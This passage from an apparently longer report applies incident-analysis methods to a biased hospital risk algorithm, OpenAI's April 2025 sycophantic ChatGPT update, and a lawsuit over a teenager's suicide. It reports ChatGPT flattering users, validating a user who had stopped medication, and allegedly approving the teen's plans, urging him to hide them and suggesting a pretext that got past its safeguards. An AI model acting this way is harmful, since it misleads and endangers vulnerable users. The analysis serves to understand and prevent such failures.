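Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the top 3 percent of scores when the model predicted total costs, 21.0 percent when it predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year.

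The top group under the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1 percent of all spending, compared with 16.5 percent under the cost model, so a hospital that runs the programme mainly to save money might prefer predicting cost. Obermeyer and colleagues reply that these programmes do not reduce costs overall and work mainly by preventing health crises, which is an argument for predicting avoidable costs or illness.

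The manufacturer then repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients nationwide. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. With a new label that combined predictions of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most of the lessons from Tempe or San Francisco, but it concerns scores rather than patients' health. Nobody enrolled patients using the new label and followed them to see whether they did better. The bias measure also counts chronic conditions, so a model trained partly on health was likely to do well on it.

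The best-known figure from Obermeyer and colleagues' study is that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. It comes from a simulation in which they replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick at the margin. The figure measures the size of the disparity, but a new label should not be expected to produce that result, because the simulation used each patient's actual number of conditions, which can't be known in advance.

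### The CAST analysis

Walsh and Schulker follow the usual five steps. In the first, they define the loss as death or injury, and the hazard as a system that does not enrol high-risk patients. Their safety constraint is that the system must enrol them. The loss is plausible, but no one has counted the patients harmed by missing the programme. The constraint is too broad, because a programme with limited places cannot take every high-risk patient, and a model that overlooked Black and white patients equally often would violate it just as much. They could have required that patients with equal needs have an equal chance of a place, which would have described the actual failure and shown what to measure.

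Their control structure has four controllers. The hospital's administrators approve or reject the algorithm, the machine-learning engineers train it on past claims, and the algorithm and the doctors enrol patients. In the third step, Walsh and Schulker describe each controller's part in the loss.

| Controller | Role in the loss | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect stand-in for need | They could not see how the model worked; no feedback about its effectiveness in use |
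| Engineers | Chose that stand-in | Limited awareness of the medical and social context; no better measure available; no feedback about effectiveness in use |
| Algorithm | Did not assign patients with complex needs to the programme | It predicted future claims instead of future needs |
| Doctors | Did not assign these patients either | The model assigned patients automatically; they trusted it; they showed a similar bias |

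Some of these reasons are doubtful. A better measure was available, since the algorithm's own inputs included diagnosis codes, and Walsh and Schulker themselves recommend the number of chronic conditions as a new label. The 2019 study explains the engineers' choice more convincingly. Saving money was one of the programme's goals, claims data record costs conveniently, and the whole industry worked this way. The Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. So the engineers did have feedback, but it measured the wrong thing, like the valve display at Three Mile Island.

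The weakness is understandable because this analysis, like the CAST study of the Tempe crash, presents no interviews with the people involved.

In the fourth step, Walsh and Schulker identify three flaws in the structure as a whole. The algorithm had too much authority over decisions. Doctors, administrators and engineers received no information about how it performed in use. And the people who knew patients' circumstances did not know how the model produced its scores, while the engineers lacked the knowledge that doctors and administrators could have given them. The fifth step produces four recommendations:

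1. Include subject experts and diverse panels in the design and review of algorithms.
2. Choose a different label, such as the number of active chronic conditions.
3. Collect and publish the results of the algorithm's decisions, with patients' identities removed.
4. Explore other ways of dividing the work between the model and doctors.

Obermeyer and colleagues had already tested the new label as a fix. The other three lessons are additions because they address the review before release, the monitoring afterwards and the role of doctors, which a new label doesn't change.

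### What the added lessons would have caught

**Expert review** could have caught the problem before any hospital used the algorithm. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the US health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so anyone familiar with that work had reason to question cost as a label. But non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies built similar tools despite their medical expertise. A review panel helps only if somebody on it asks what the model predicts and has the power to delay its release. Nobody has tested whether such a panel would have caught the problem here.

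A statistical check could support the panel. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a trial of a tool called AEquity on data from this case. With records from 1,024 patients, 3 percent of those available, AEquity could identify the least biased of three labels. The check therefore doesn't need much data, but a person still has to include a measure of health among the candidate labels.

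Published results could have revealed the bias while the algorithm was in use, but only with the right comparison. Black patients made up 11.9 percent of the sample and 19.2 percent of those enrolled, so a hospital that published only these two figures would have seemed to favour Black patients.

Walsh and Schulker suggest tracking the number of chronic conditions among enrolled patients. This is closer to the right check, but it could raise a false alarm. Black patients in the sample were sicker on average, with 1.9 conditions to white patients' 1.2, so the Black patients above any cut-off might be sicker as a group even if the model treated equally sick people alike. The check has to compare patients with the same score, as the 2019 study did. That study was in effect a one-off version of this recommendation, and it found the bias. It is less clear whether hospitals would repeat the comparison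 every year and act on the results.

**Changing the doctors' role** is the only added lesson that the study partly tests, because the hospital already had doctors in the loop. Walsh and Schulker list several alternatives, such as giving the doctor a recommendation or using the model to audit the doctor's decisions, but write that these would work "only if doctors don't have the same bias."

Obermeyer and colleagues compared the hospital's actual enrolments with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

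| How patients get a place | Share of enrolled patients who are Black | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrolment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Random choice among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost overall | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Highest predicted number of conditions overall | 29.2% | 7.6% |

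On these two measures, the patients the hospital enrolled hardly differed from a random draw among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, although by their own test the difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent could easily be due to chance. The result also weakens Optum's defence, reported by Morse in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*, that the study's conclusions were "misleading" because health systems use many kinds of data besides cost to select patients. This hospital used other data too, and it made little difference to which patients were enrolled.

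The doctors may have shared the model's bias, but they may instead have trusted the score, lacked time to question it, or chosen patients who seemed likely to cooperate. Administrative rules also affected enrolment, and the simulations leave those out. Each explanation calls for a different remedy. For example, training might reduce a bias, but it would not give doctors more time to question the score.

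The third row of the table suggests that the hospital could have kept the cost score and used a separate prediction of health to choose among patients with similar scores. This more promising arrangement would have enrolled almost as many Black patients as a purely health-based model. A doctor needs information that does not have the same flaw as the score, just as the lamp shop's reviewer needed the current terms and conditions. The simulation assumes that doctors would always follow the health prediction.

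| Recommendation | Could it have caught the bias? | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and diverse review | Yes, before release, if a reviewer questioned the label | No |
| Different label | It removes most of the measured bias | Yes, on hospital and national data, but not on patients' health |
| Published results | Yes, during use, if they compare illness at equal scores | Only as a single study |
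| Different role for doctors | Probably not without separate information about health | Partly, through past enrolments and simulations |

For this algorithm alone, changing the label fixes most of the problem. The argument for the added lessons is that they could help with other algorithms. The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes the same kind of mistake elsewhere in health care. For instance, an emergency triage score depends partly on the resources a patient will probably use, which vary with race and insurance as well as with the urgency of the illness. Correcting the care management algorithm's label does not help patients triaged with this score, but a routine review of labels might.

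But CAST was not necessary to reach that conclusion. Four years before Walsh and Schulker's analysis, the *Playbook* recommended that organisations put a senior person in charge of their algorithms, consult a diverse group and carry out regular audits. It is also more precise about what to audit than the recommendation to "publish the results". Under the *Playbook*, organisations write down what an algorithm should predict, compare this with what it does predict, and check both across groups.

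Other researchers have applied different frameworks to the same case and drawn different lessons. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* attributes the failure to possible gaps in what data scientists, compliance teams and clinicians knew, which suggests training as a remedy. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* calls for an audit of the label before release and regular reports comparing each group's enrolment with its clinical need. All of these analyses rely on the 2019 study, and the researchers knew from the start that the label was at fault. They all agree that someone should have examined it, but that is weak evidence that any of the frameworks would have found the problem without that knowledge.

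### Regulators, buyers and the years after 2019

Walsh and Schulker's control structure stops at the hospital and the engineers, leaving out UnitedHealth's managers, government health programmes and regulators. Yet New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth's chief executive on 25 October 2019, the day after the study appeared. According to Government Technology, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

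CAST allows analysts to include regulators, as the study of the Tempe crash did, but these analysts drew the boundary in a way that left them out. Leaving them out matters because the tested fix did not spread on its own. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the US Senate, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms he and his colleagues had studied "remain in use today". The manufacturer had worked with the researchers on a better label, but other developers had no obligation to follow, and hospitals could keep buying tools that predicted cost but were sold as predicting "health risk".

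Obermeyer proposes that public programmes such as Medicare and Medicaid pay only for algorithms whose developers state plainly what the algorithms predict, and whose accuracy holds up on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. He has an interest in this, since he co-founded a company that evaluates algorithms, although it offers that service free of charge. His proposal still adds a lesson that neither the new label nor the CAST analysis supplies. The old label most likely survived because customers kept paying for it, and the proposal addresses that.

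### The review of 100 incidents

Walsh and Schulker also looked for patterns across 100 cases from the AI Incident Database. They drew on a subset classified under a scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and kept cases in which an AI system had caused, or nearly caused, tangible harm such as injury or damage. They then sorted the cases by loss and by hazard, identifying 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards.

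The most common losses were death or injury and damage to property. These occurred mainly with AI systems that move, such as cars, but also with software that supports medical decisions. The usual hazard was a system failing to keep a minimum distance from people or objects. Loss of freedom, income or benefits was also common, mainly where software supported decisions in courts, workplaces and social services. The typical hazards there were imposing a penalty or withholding a benefit. Walsh and Schulker note that none of these losses or hazards is specific to AI, although the unsafe actions behind them may be.

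The review supports the conclusion that software that only produces a score can cause serious losses, as a car can, and that analysts can describe both in the same terms. This is useful for a company that wants a starting list of hazards for a new product. The review cannot show how often such losses happen, because the database contains only reported incidents. Injury and damage are also prominent partly because the review was designed to study tangible harm.

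The categories also don't explain why anything went wrong. The Uber and Cruise crashes would probably both count as failures to keep a minimum distance, but they needed different fixes. Uber's engineers had to make the software store a pedestrian's earlier positions, and Cruise's had to stop a car from driving off after hitting a pedestrian. Walsh and Schulker also conclude that certain unsafe actions and scenarios recur across AI systems, and that the solutions include transparency, expert involvement and continuous monitoring. They may be right, but they present a full CAST analysis of only one incident and would need to analyse many more of the 100 to establish this.

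## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users, 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its chatbot, ChatGPT, flatter users, and withdrew it within days. The cause resembles that of the hospital algorithm's bias. Engineers wanted the model to help users but trained it partly on whether users liked its answers, which was easier to record. The case is a good test of the Swiss cheese model because OpenAI had several checks between a new model and the public, and later described what they had shown. The following analysis is original and based on OpenAI's own statements and press interviews with its staff.

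*Sycophancy* is an AI model's tendency to seek people's approval at the expense of accuracy or their real interests. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects examples that users reported after the update. ChatGPT praised a plan to sell "shit on a stick". It also gave a potentially dangerous answer to a user who had stopped taking medication and heard radio signals through the walls: "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

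The update changed GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. Staff watched the feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed its system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, chief executive Sam Altman announced on Tuesday that free users had the earlier version again and paid users should get it soon.

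### Two explanations in one week

OpenAI published a short explanation during that week and a longer one on Friday 2 May. The short one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, is close to a single-cause postmortem. OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and its fix was to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also promised broader evaluations and more testing by users, but did not say what its existing tests had shown. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) called this post "relatively thin" and compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage.

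The longer explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company trains an update. The model writes answers to prompts, and several *reward signals* rate them on qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. Training then makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

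Changes that are harmless individually can cause harm together. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main reward signal gives a frank answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and that each of three changes shifts the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. The frank answer still scores 0.6 points higher after one change and 0.2 higher after two. After all three it scores 0.2 lower, and training starts to favour flattery. Undoing any one change would prevent this, so an engineer could truthfully blame any of them and still give an incomplete explanation.

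OpenAI called its account an "early assessment". *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites the update as a failure whose cause was not obvious even to the developer. Later reporting suggests that some of the update's changes mattered more than others. According to The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (2025), staff who examined the update concluded that they had given too much weight to conversations users liked. Four employees also mentioned an automated tool that assessed whether users were happy with a conversation, and sometimes gave good marks when the chatbot had expressed emotional closeness. Neither of OpenAI's posts mentions this tool.

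The posts also do not list the system prompt among the causes. But Georgetown Law quotes an OpenAI model designer who wrote that the update "originally launched with a system message that had unintended behavior effects". Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker had extracted the prompt and found an instruction to match the user's "vibe". The hacker's version is unconfirmed, but the designer's remark makes the prompt a likely contributing factor, and it was the quickest one to correct.

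### Six checks and what they showed

OpenAI's longer explanation covers more than one cause, and the release process it describes can be laid out as layers of defence. *Offline evaluations* test how a model answers a fixed set of messages. In an *A/B test*, a small share of users get the new version, and the company compares their reactions with other users'.

| Layer | What it measured | What it signalled | Why the update passed |
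|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness | Generally good results | None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Good enough for release | Flattery of ordinary users was not a main concern |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use, judged against OpenAI's principles | Something was slightly "off" | Their doubts could not block a launch |
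| A/B test | Thumbs up or down, preferred answers and usage | Users liked the update | Flattery tends to improve these results |
| Launch decision | All of the above | Release | Decision-makers trusted users' reactions over the testers' doubts |
| Monitoring after release | Early usage, user feedback and internal signals | A serious problem within two days | The update had already reached everyone |

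The gap in the offline evaluations is hard to excuse. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already prohibited sycophancy. In CAST's terms, OpenAI had documented a safety constraint, but no release test enforced it. Such a test was feasible, since The New York Times reports that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, agrees in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that OpenAI should have had one but also asks what it would have shown. His question is reasonable, because a test that checks whether a model agrees with false statements, for example, might not reveal that it praises bad business plans.

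The accounts differ over what the expert testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that "sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. The New York Times reports that the Model Behavior team, which handles ChatGPT's tone, found the update too eager to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be literally true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. But they suggest different fixes. OpenAI needed a better test if nobody recognised the problem, or a way for the team to stop the release if the team did recognise it.

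### A check that favoured the fault

Several of these layers were not independent, because they relied on what users liked in the moment. Training made flattering answers more likely because users rated them highly, and the model then did well in the A/B test for the same reason. The lamp shop's three checks were similarly weak because they all relied on one outdated page. But those checks only let a wrong answer through, while OpenAI's A/B test could favour a more flattering model.

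OpenAI used the A/B test to choose between versions of the update. According to The New York Times, engineers made many versions and kept the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. One version, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. If some versions flattered users more than others, choosing this way would tend to favor a more flattering one, and testing more versions would make that more likely. The Swiss cheese model treats a test as a barrier that a hazard can slip through, so it cannot easily show a test selecting for the hazard.

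The offline evaluations, by contrast, failed because they did not measure the problem at all. The expert testers were the most independent layer, and they did notice something was wrong. Hiring more of them would therefore have helped little as long as good A/B results could outweigh their doubts.

Monitoring after release also relied on users, but it revealed the problem quickly. One plausible reason is that an A/B test adds up many small reactions to single answers, while the complaints came from the most vocal users, who described what was wrong. OpenAI later promised an "alpha" phase in which volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch. This could bring in such users earlier.

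However, monitoring had missed an earlier problem. The New York Times reports that the version OpenAI restored, known as GG and released in late March, was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not want to go back further because GG had brought gains in maths, science and coding. Its posts described the restored version only as more balanced. The company later said it had also adjusted this version's system prompt, but that such changes affect a model less than further training does. The rollback therefore removed the worst of the flattery and probably left some of it in place.

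### Goals, authority and feedback

The layers show where the update got through, but not why OpenAI gave users' reactions so much weight. A CAST analyst would ask why the release made sense to the people who approved it. OpenAI's posts contain little about this, so most of the evidence comes from journalists. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously. The newspaper is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but many details in its account of the release come from several employees.

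**Commercial goals** gave product managers a reason to trust the A/B test. By April 2025, the share of people who came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure of success. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who was overseeing the update, said that tracking usage had been controversial when it began in early 2023 because researchers did not see why it mattered. A company spokeswoman defended the measure, saying that people's return "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This belief is a process model in CAST's sense. It is reasonable when people use ChatGPT to write code or look up facts, but it does not hold when they come back for praise.

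Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) provide further evidence in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted. People involved in training told them that OpenAI had long trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on tests of science or reasoning, but users loved them. Engineers kept using the method for later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. The thumbs-up signal of April 2025 therefore added to an older reliance on users' approval. This would help explain why the March version was also sycophantic, and suggests removing the new signal alone would not have solved the problem.

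OpenAI wrote that its blocking tests mostly concerned malicious use, and that it used tests of problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. The testers could only advise. OpenAI has taken responsibility as a company ("we decided to launch the model"), but neither of its posts names the people who made the decision. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had authorised the release. The New York Times reports that Turley oversaw the update and that "performance metrics won out over vibes", but this does not settle who approved the launch. An investigator would need to know whether that person was also responsible for increasing ChatGPT's use.

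Georgetown Law also lists earlier signs that OpenAI was giving safety less priority, including the departure of many safety researchers and a report that the company had cut the time for safety tests. These are plausible background conditions, but nothing published shows that longer tests would have caught the flattery, since the tests mostly looked for other harms.

**Feedback about harm** was available inside the company but seems not to have influenced the decision. In March 2025 Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into them. That month OpenAI and researchers at MIT published a study in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. This does not prove that heavy use caused the problems, because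 lonely people may use a chatbot more, but it was a reason to doubt that frequent use always meant that ChatGPT was helping. Some people at OpenAI considered the study too small and not rigorous enough.

OpenAI's investigations team searched users' conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. As a result, evidence of harm reached the company through occasional emails and a single study, while managers could see growth in use every day on their dashboards.

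### OpenAI's promises and the added lessons

The table lists OpenAI's main promises from the two posts alongside lessons that go further. "Documented" and "inferred" mean the same as in the Cruise case.

| Weak point | OpenAI's promise | Added lesson | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release test for sycophancy | Add one | Engineers keep at least one such test separate from training | Inferred |
| Users' approval helped to choose the version | Give long-term satisfaction more weight; improve A/B tests | Product managers never choose between versions on approval and usage alone | Documented |
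| Testers' doubts did not stop the launch | Let behaviour problems block a launch, even without firm numbers | Executives give this power to a named person outside the product team | Inferred |
| The restored version was also sycophantic | None | Engineers test an old version again before restoring it | Documented |
| Nobody searched conversations for distress | Make personal advice a larger part of safety work | Safety staff check samples of conversations and report to whoever approves updates | Documented |
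| Growth in use counted as success | None | Executives pair every target for use with a limit on harm | Inferred |

OpenAI's longer post already adds a lot to its short one. Its most important promise is to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, which directly addresses what went wrong in April. OpenAI also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. Laying out the release process as layers adds the second lesson in the table, and CAST's questions lead to the third, fifth and sixth. Anyone who knew that GG was also sycophantic could draw the fourth without a special method. OpenAI knew this but left it out of its posts.

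By November 2025 OpenAI was searching conversations for discussions of suicide and self-harm, which covers part of the fifth lesson. The company also told the Wall Street Journal that it had adjusted training so that user feedback would not have too much influence. The lesson about usage targets seems to have had less effect. In October 2025 Turley told staff that the newer, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo with the goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. In a December memo Altman called for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. OpenAI says that it balances such feedback with expert review and extensive testing. That may be enough, but the company was still under the pressure that favoured the April update.

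### Tests since 2025

OpenAI did start measuring sycophancy. Its next major model, GPT-5, replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes how OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. OpenAI then tested the result offline and on real conversations from early A/B tests.

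| Model | Offline sycophancy score (lower is better) | Change in real conversations compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Latest GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, standard version | 0.052 | 69% less common for free users, 75% for paid users |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | Not reported |

The A/B test now measured flattery as well as what users liked, a clear improvement on April. But OpenAI did not state whether the evaluations used the same scoring method as the training. If they did, the model could have learned kinds of flattery that the scoring doesn't detect, and both tests would miss them too. The drop would still be real for the kinds it does detect.

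Some users disliked the improvement and found GPT-5 cold, and Altman soon made GPT-4o available again to paying subscribers. A company can therefore release a new model that passes its own sycophancy test and still offer the old one because customers ask for it.

Later safety reports focus more on related dangers. In October 2025 OpenAI added test sets for mental health and for *emotional reliance*, meaning unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August report on ChatGPT's new default models, covers both topics but has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still test for sycophancy without publishing the results. The other tests can't replace a sycophancy test, because a chatbot can discourage dependence and still praise a bad business plan.

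The August 2026 release also shows how OpenAI now handles checks that disagree. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1 percent of the replies from one of the new models, GPT-5.6 Sol, followed OpenAI's rules, a statistically significant drop from 96.7 percent for the previous default model. OpenAI released the model anyway, noting that trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and promised to investigate the difference. This looks like April 2025, when encouraging results from users also outweighed a warning. But the new trials measured harmful replies, which is much better evidence than whether users liked the replies. They could still miss a rare problem, and OpenAI had written in the GPT-5 report that emotional distress is hard to measure because it is rare.

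OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published that September, reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also describes new alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) that can block a model even from use inside the company. OpenAI introduced them mainly because Astra can carry out cyberattacks. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had already estimated how often that model would produce forbidden content in conversations typical of real use. The same method could help against sycophancy by giving whoever approves a launch an estimate of how often the model flatters users, to weigh against the A/B results.

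## A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with ChatGPT, 2025

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of writing to ChatGPT about ending his life. In August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. There seems to be no published multi-causal analysis of his death, so the AcciMap below is an original reconstruction. It relies on court filings, OpenAI's statements and press reports, and it leaves out all details of method. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 to reach the national crisis line.)

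The evidence is weaker than in the Tempe case, where the NTSB had the car's data and no stake in the outcome. Here each side's lawyers chose what to quote, and the full record of Adam's chats is under seal.

### What the two sides state

Adam's parents give their account in the *First Amended Complaint* (2025). He began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness, anxiety, and losing his grandmother and his dog. In December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. His time on ChatGPT rose from under an hour a day that month to nearly four hours a day by March.

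His parents allege that ChatGPT gave him information about methods, wrote approvingly of his plans and offered to help with a farewell letter. It also called it "honestly wise" not to open up to his mother. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plan and stop him, it urged him to keep the sign out of view. He told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts in his last three weeks. According to his parents, it suggested that he seek help but never ended a conversation, and OpenAI alerted nobody.

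OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT did not cause the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company counted more than 100 times when the chatbot directed Adam to seek help. OpenAI also pointed to risk factors from several years before he used ChatGPT, including recurring suicidal thoughts. According to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports. The company accused the parents of quoting selectively, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI gave the court the full transcripts.

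Both sides agree that Adam discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months and that ChatGPT recommended help many times. They also accept that his suicidal thoughts began before these conversations, since his parents quote a message in which he said they started at about age 11. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. It formally denies all the allegations, but its public objection to the quoted chats is that they lack context.

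No court appears to have ruled on what caused the death. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge combined the case with eleven others against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. By December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits under Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

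### A defect, misuse or an earlier illness

Adam's parents attribute his death to a defective product. They argue that OpenAI built GPT-4o to keep people talking, dropped a rule that had made ChatGPT refuse to discuss self-harm, and rushed the model to market. Besides damages, they want a court to order age verification, parental consent, reports to parents, refusals that users cannot get around, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, and quarterly audits. Their account includes several factors and is single-cause only in that all of them lie within one company.

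Part of the parents' claim depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Under strict product liability, a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful, but the rule doesn't cover services. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. Courts have usually treated software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. The parents also claim negligence, which doesn't depend on this distinction.

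In its answer, quoted by TechSpot, OpenAI argues in part that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT "caused or contributed to" the harm. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI says he broke its rules by using ChatGPT without parental permission, using it for self-harm, and bypassing its safety measures. If misuse was the cause, the remedy is to enforce the rules better. But a ban in the terms of service is unlikely to stop a teenager in crisis, just as Uber's ban on phones did not stop its operators from using them. Adam's parents allege that ChatGPT's memory had recorded his age, and that the chatbot itself suggested a pretext under which it would answer. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, told Futurism that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

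The third explanation is **an illness that predated the chatbot**. OpenAI's public statements support this explanation, though they refer to risk factors rather than a diagnosis. The remedy would be earlier recognition and better mental health care. There is good evidence that the suicidal thoughts came first, but that does not rule out a contribution from ChatGPT, because replies that approve of suicide may especially affect someone who is already suicidal.

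These explanations are compatible. The parents call OpenAI's conduct a "substantial factor", which allows for other causes, as does OpenAI's phrase "caused or contributed to". According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*, the company has also raised comparative fault, a defence under which the court would divide responsibility among several parties.

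### Contribution without a measure

Suicide almost always has several causes, which makes an AcciMap hard to finish. Analysts usually test an arrow on the map by asking whether the effect would have happened without the cause, but they can't answer that confidently for Adam's death. He might have lived if ChatGPT had answered differently, or he might have died anyway.

Statistics on users do not establish whether ChatGPT contributed to the boy's death. In a September 2025 interview that the parents cite, Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and still died. With so many users, some would die by suicide even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The figure also leaves out people whom ChatGPT may have helped. To estimate its overall effect, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use it, and even then they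 would learn little about how it affected this boy.

Without ChatGPT, Adam might have found information about methods elsewhere. Advice to hide his plan from his family would have been harder to find, because a search engine does not reply to a message about wanting to be stopped. The advice is therefore the more plausible contributing factor, though this is a judgement about what he would have done.

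An AcciMap cannot divide responsibility either. A jury may have to put a percentage on each party's fault, and the diagram offers no help with that. (A British coroner faced a similar question of contribution after the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell.)

An analyst can look for ways to prevent similar cases without being certain that ChatGPT's replies contributed to the death. ChatGPT should not help a child plan a suicide, whether or not its replies change the outcome, so the analyst can ask why it gave such replies and why nobody who could help found out.

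### The AcciMap

Each row of the table below rates the evidence for one arrow. "Strong" means that OpenAI's own statements, or evidence from both sides, support the link. "Disputed" means that the parties interpret the evidence differently, and "missing" means that no public evidence connects the two factors.

| Level | Contributing factor | What it may have led to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and regulation | No state law required chatbot companies to have a crisis procedure | OpenAI alone decided how to handle conversations about suicide | Strong |
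| Company priorities | Pressure to increase use | Memory switched on by default; a warm, affirming style | Disputed |
| Company priorities | Hurried launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 | Weak safeguards for suicidal users in spring 2025 | Missing |
| Monitoring and escalation | Parental consent rule without an age check | A 16-year-old had an account without special protection | Strong |
| Monitoring and escalation | No staff looked for users in distress | Nobody at OpenAI intervened | Strong |
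| Model and safeguards | Instruction not to quit conversations about mental health | ChatGPT kept discussing suicide | Disputed |
| Model and safeguards | Safeguards weaken in long conversations | Replies that broke OpenAI's own rules | Disputed |
| Model and safeguards | Training that favoured agreeable answers | Replies that affirmed his despair | Missing |
| User's circumstances | Earlier suicidal thoughts, loneliness and recent losses | He took his distress to ChatGPT | Strong |
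| Conversation | Advice not to confide in his mother | His family knew less about the danger | Disputed |
| Conversation | Information about methods and approval of his plans | His death | Disputed |

The strong arrows mostly concern missing protections. It is easier to establish that a protection was missing than to establish the effect of a particular reply, but a law or an age check might still have made no difference to Adam.

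The causal arrow from the hurried launch is weak for two reasons. Adam's parents allege that OpenAI moved the release to the day before a Google event and squeezed months of safety tests into a week. First, the employees they quote on the "squeezed" process belonged to a team that tests for catastrophic risks, not for how a model responds to a suicidal teenager. Second, OpenAI updated the model several times in the eleven months between the launch and Adam's death.

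The flattering April update also can't explain Adam's death, because it came out almost two weeks after he died. The late March version was reportedly sycophantic too, but nobody has published a test of whether a less agreeable model would have answered his messages differently.

### A changed rule or a rule that failed

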